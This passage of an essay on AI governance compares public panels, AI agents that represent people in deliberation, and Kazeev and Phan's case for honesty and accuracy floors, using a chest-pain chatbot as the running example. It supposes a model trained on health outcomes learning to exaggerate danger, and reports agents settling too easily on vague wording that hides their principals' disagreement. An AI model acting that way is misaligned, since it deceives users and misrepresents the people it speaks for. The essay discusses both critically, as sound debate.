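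Other proposals aim to make public input permanent. Landemore's independent citizens' assembly is the most ambitious. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec as an evolving document and says the company is investing in public feedback mechanisms, though OpenAI keeps the final decision.

A panel of 2,000 people cannot meet every time a developer adjusts a model. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, tested a cheaper method, in which an AI agent interviews each person and then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents. The researchers had 746 people try three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities: taking part themselves in a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent in their place, or giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone.

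Most people preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent came second, closing 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But all the other participants in these discussions were AI agents playing invented people, so the results don't show how people would feel about agents that negotiated with their real neighbors' agents.

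In earlier experiments with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that some people had more influence than others. They measured how closely each final budget matched the one a person wanted. If she wanted to split the money 40–30–20–10 among four priorities and the group chose 25 for each, the budgets would overlap by 80%. Across 5,947 discussions, people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those built on one of Anthropic's Claude models. A person could therefore have more influence because she bought a better agent or knew how to instruct it.

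The agents also agreed too easily. When they wrote policies in words instead of dividing a budget, every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. A group of agents might settle on "appropriate caution" for chest pain, which would hide disagreement among the people they represent about what that means. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. For the medical rule, agents could help identify when people's views have shifted enough to justify a new panel, and the people themselves could then decide.

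### The case for principles over preferences

A critic could accept every part of this design and still reject its purpose. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan argue that developers should not align AI with combined human preferences. A fair procedure can produce a bad rule, because people can hold harmful views sincerely and after reflection. The paper cites an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide, including majorities in some countries, think children need physical punishment to be raised properly. A representative panel in one of those countries might tell a chatbot to recommend physical punishment.

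Kazeev and Phan would instead hold every model to a minimum standard, or floor, of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, the model should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem. Developers can test all of these standards against something other than popularity. For example, they can compare medical advice with patients' health, and a model's stated confidence with its internal probabilities.

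The floor would rule out some tempting forms of medical caution. Suppose a chatbot could save lives by exaggerating the danger of chest pain, because frightened people go to hospital sooner. A system trained only on health outcomes would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan forbid this even when it helps, and let the model choose only what to emphasize and when to say it, as an honest doctor can. A panel moved by a story about a preventable death might vote for the exaggeration.

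They also argue that explicit principles can be easier to contest than preferences hidden in a trained model. A patient who reads "never overstate a risk to change someone's behavior" can object to the rule, propose an exception or show that the chatbot broke it. OpenAI likewise says that written rules give people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve". On this view, a developer that says it aligns a model with the public's preferences is aligning it with whichever people it could afford to ask, and the process looks more democratic than it is.

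This is a strong argument against treating arena votes as a complete guide to behavior, and it applies to panels too. But someone must still choose the principles, interpret them and decide which matters most when they conflict. The public can read the constitution that Carlsmith helped write for Claude, but that doesn't give them a say in what it contains.

Kazeev and Phan partly answer this by proposing that developers publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They say this needs no new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. But a right to challenge the floor does little if nobody has to reply. OpenAI invited public input on its rules but said it was less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking ones. Challenges need to go to something like the appeal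 body in the medical design, with a deadline and the power to reopen a decision.

The choice of principles is also less technical than it appears. Kazeev and Phan concede that relying on external standards is a choice rooted in a tradition, but reply that the AI alignment community has already accepted that choice in practice. That community is a small and unusual part of the public. Kazeev and Phan also accept that how strictly a model enforces honesty is partly a compromise with what users will tolerate. Facts cannot settle how large that compromise should be.

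The two sides disagree less about medical caution than their slogans suggest. Kazeev and Phan say that when people dispute which outcome matters, choosing one is a legitimate value tradeoff, and they want AI to adapt to such differences. One such tradeoff is whether to accept more missed heart attacks in return for fewer false alarms. Their floor would remove dishonest and inaccurate answers, and the panel could choose among the rest.

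They would still disagree about who sets the floor. If a public body set it by vote, a majority could weaken the protections meant to restrain majorities. If experts set it, they could present their own preferences as standards of accuracy or competence. One compromise is to let a panel interpret and add to the floor, but require a much larger majority, at two separate votes, to remove anything from it. Somebody would have to write that rule before any panel had met, and the first panel should be able to challenge it.
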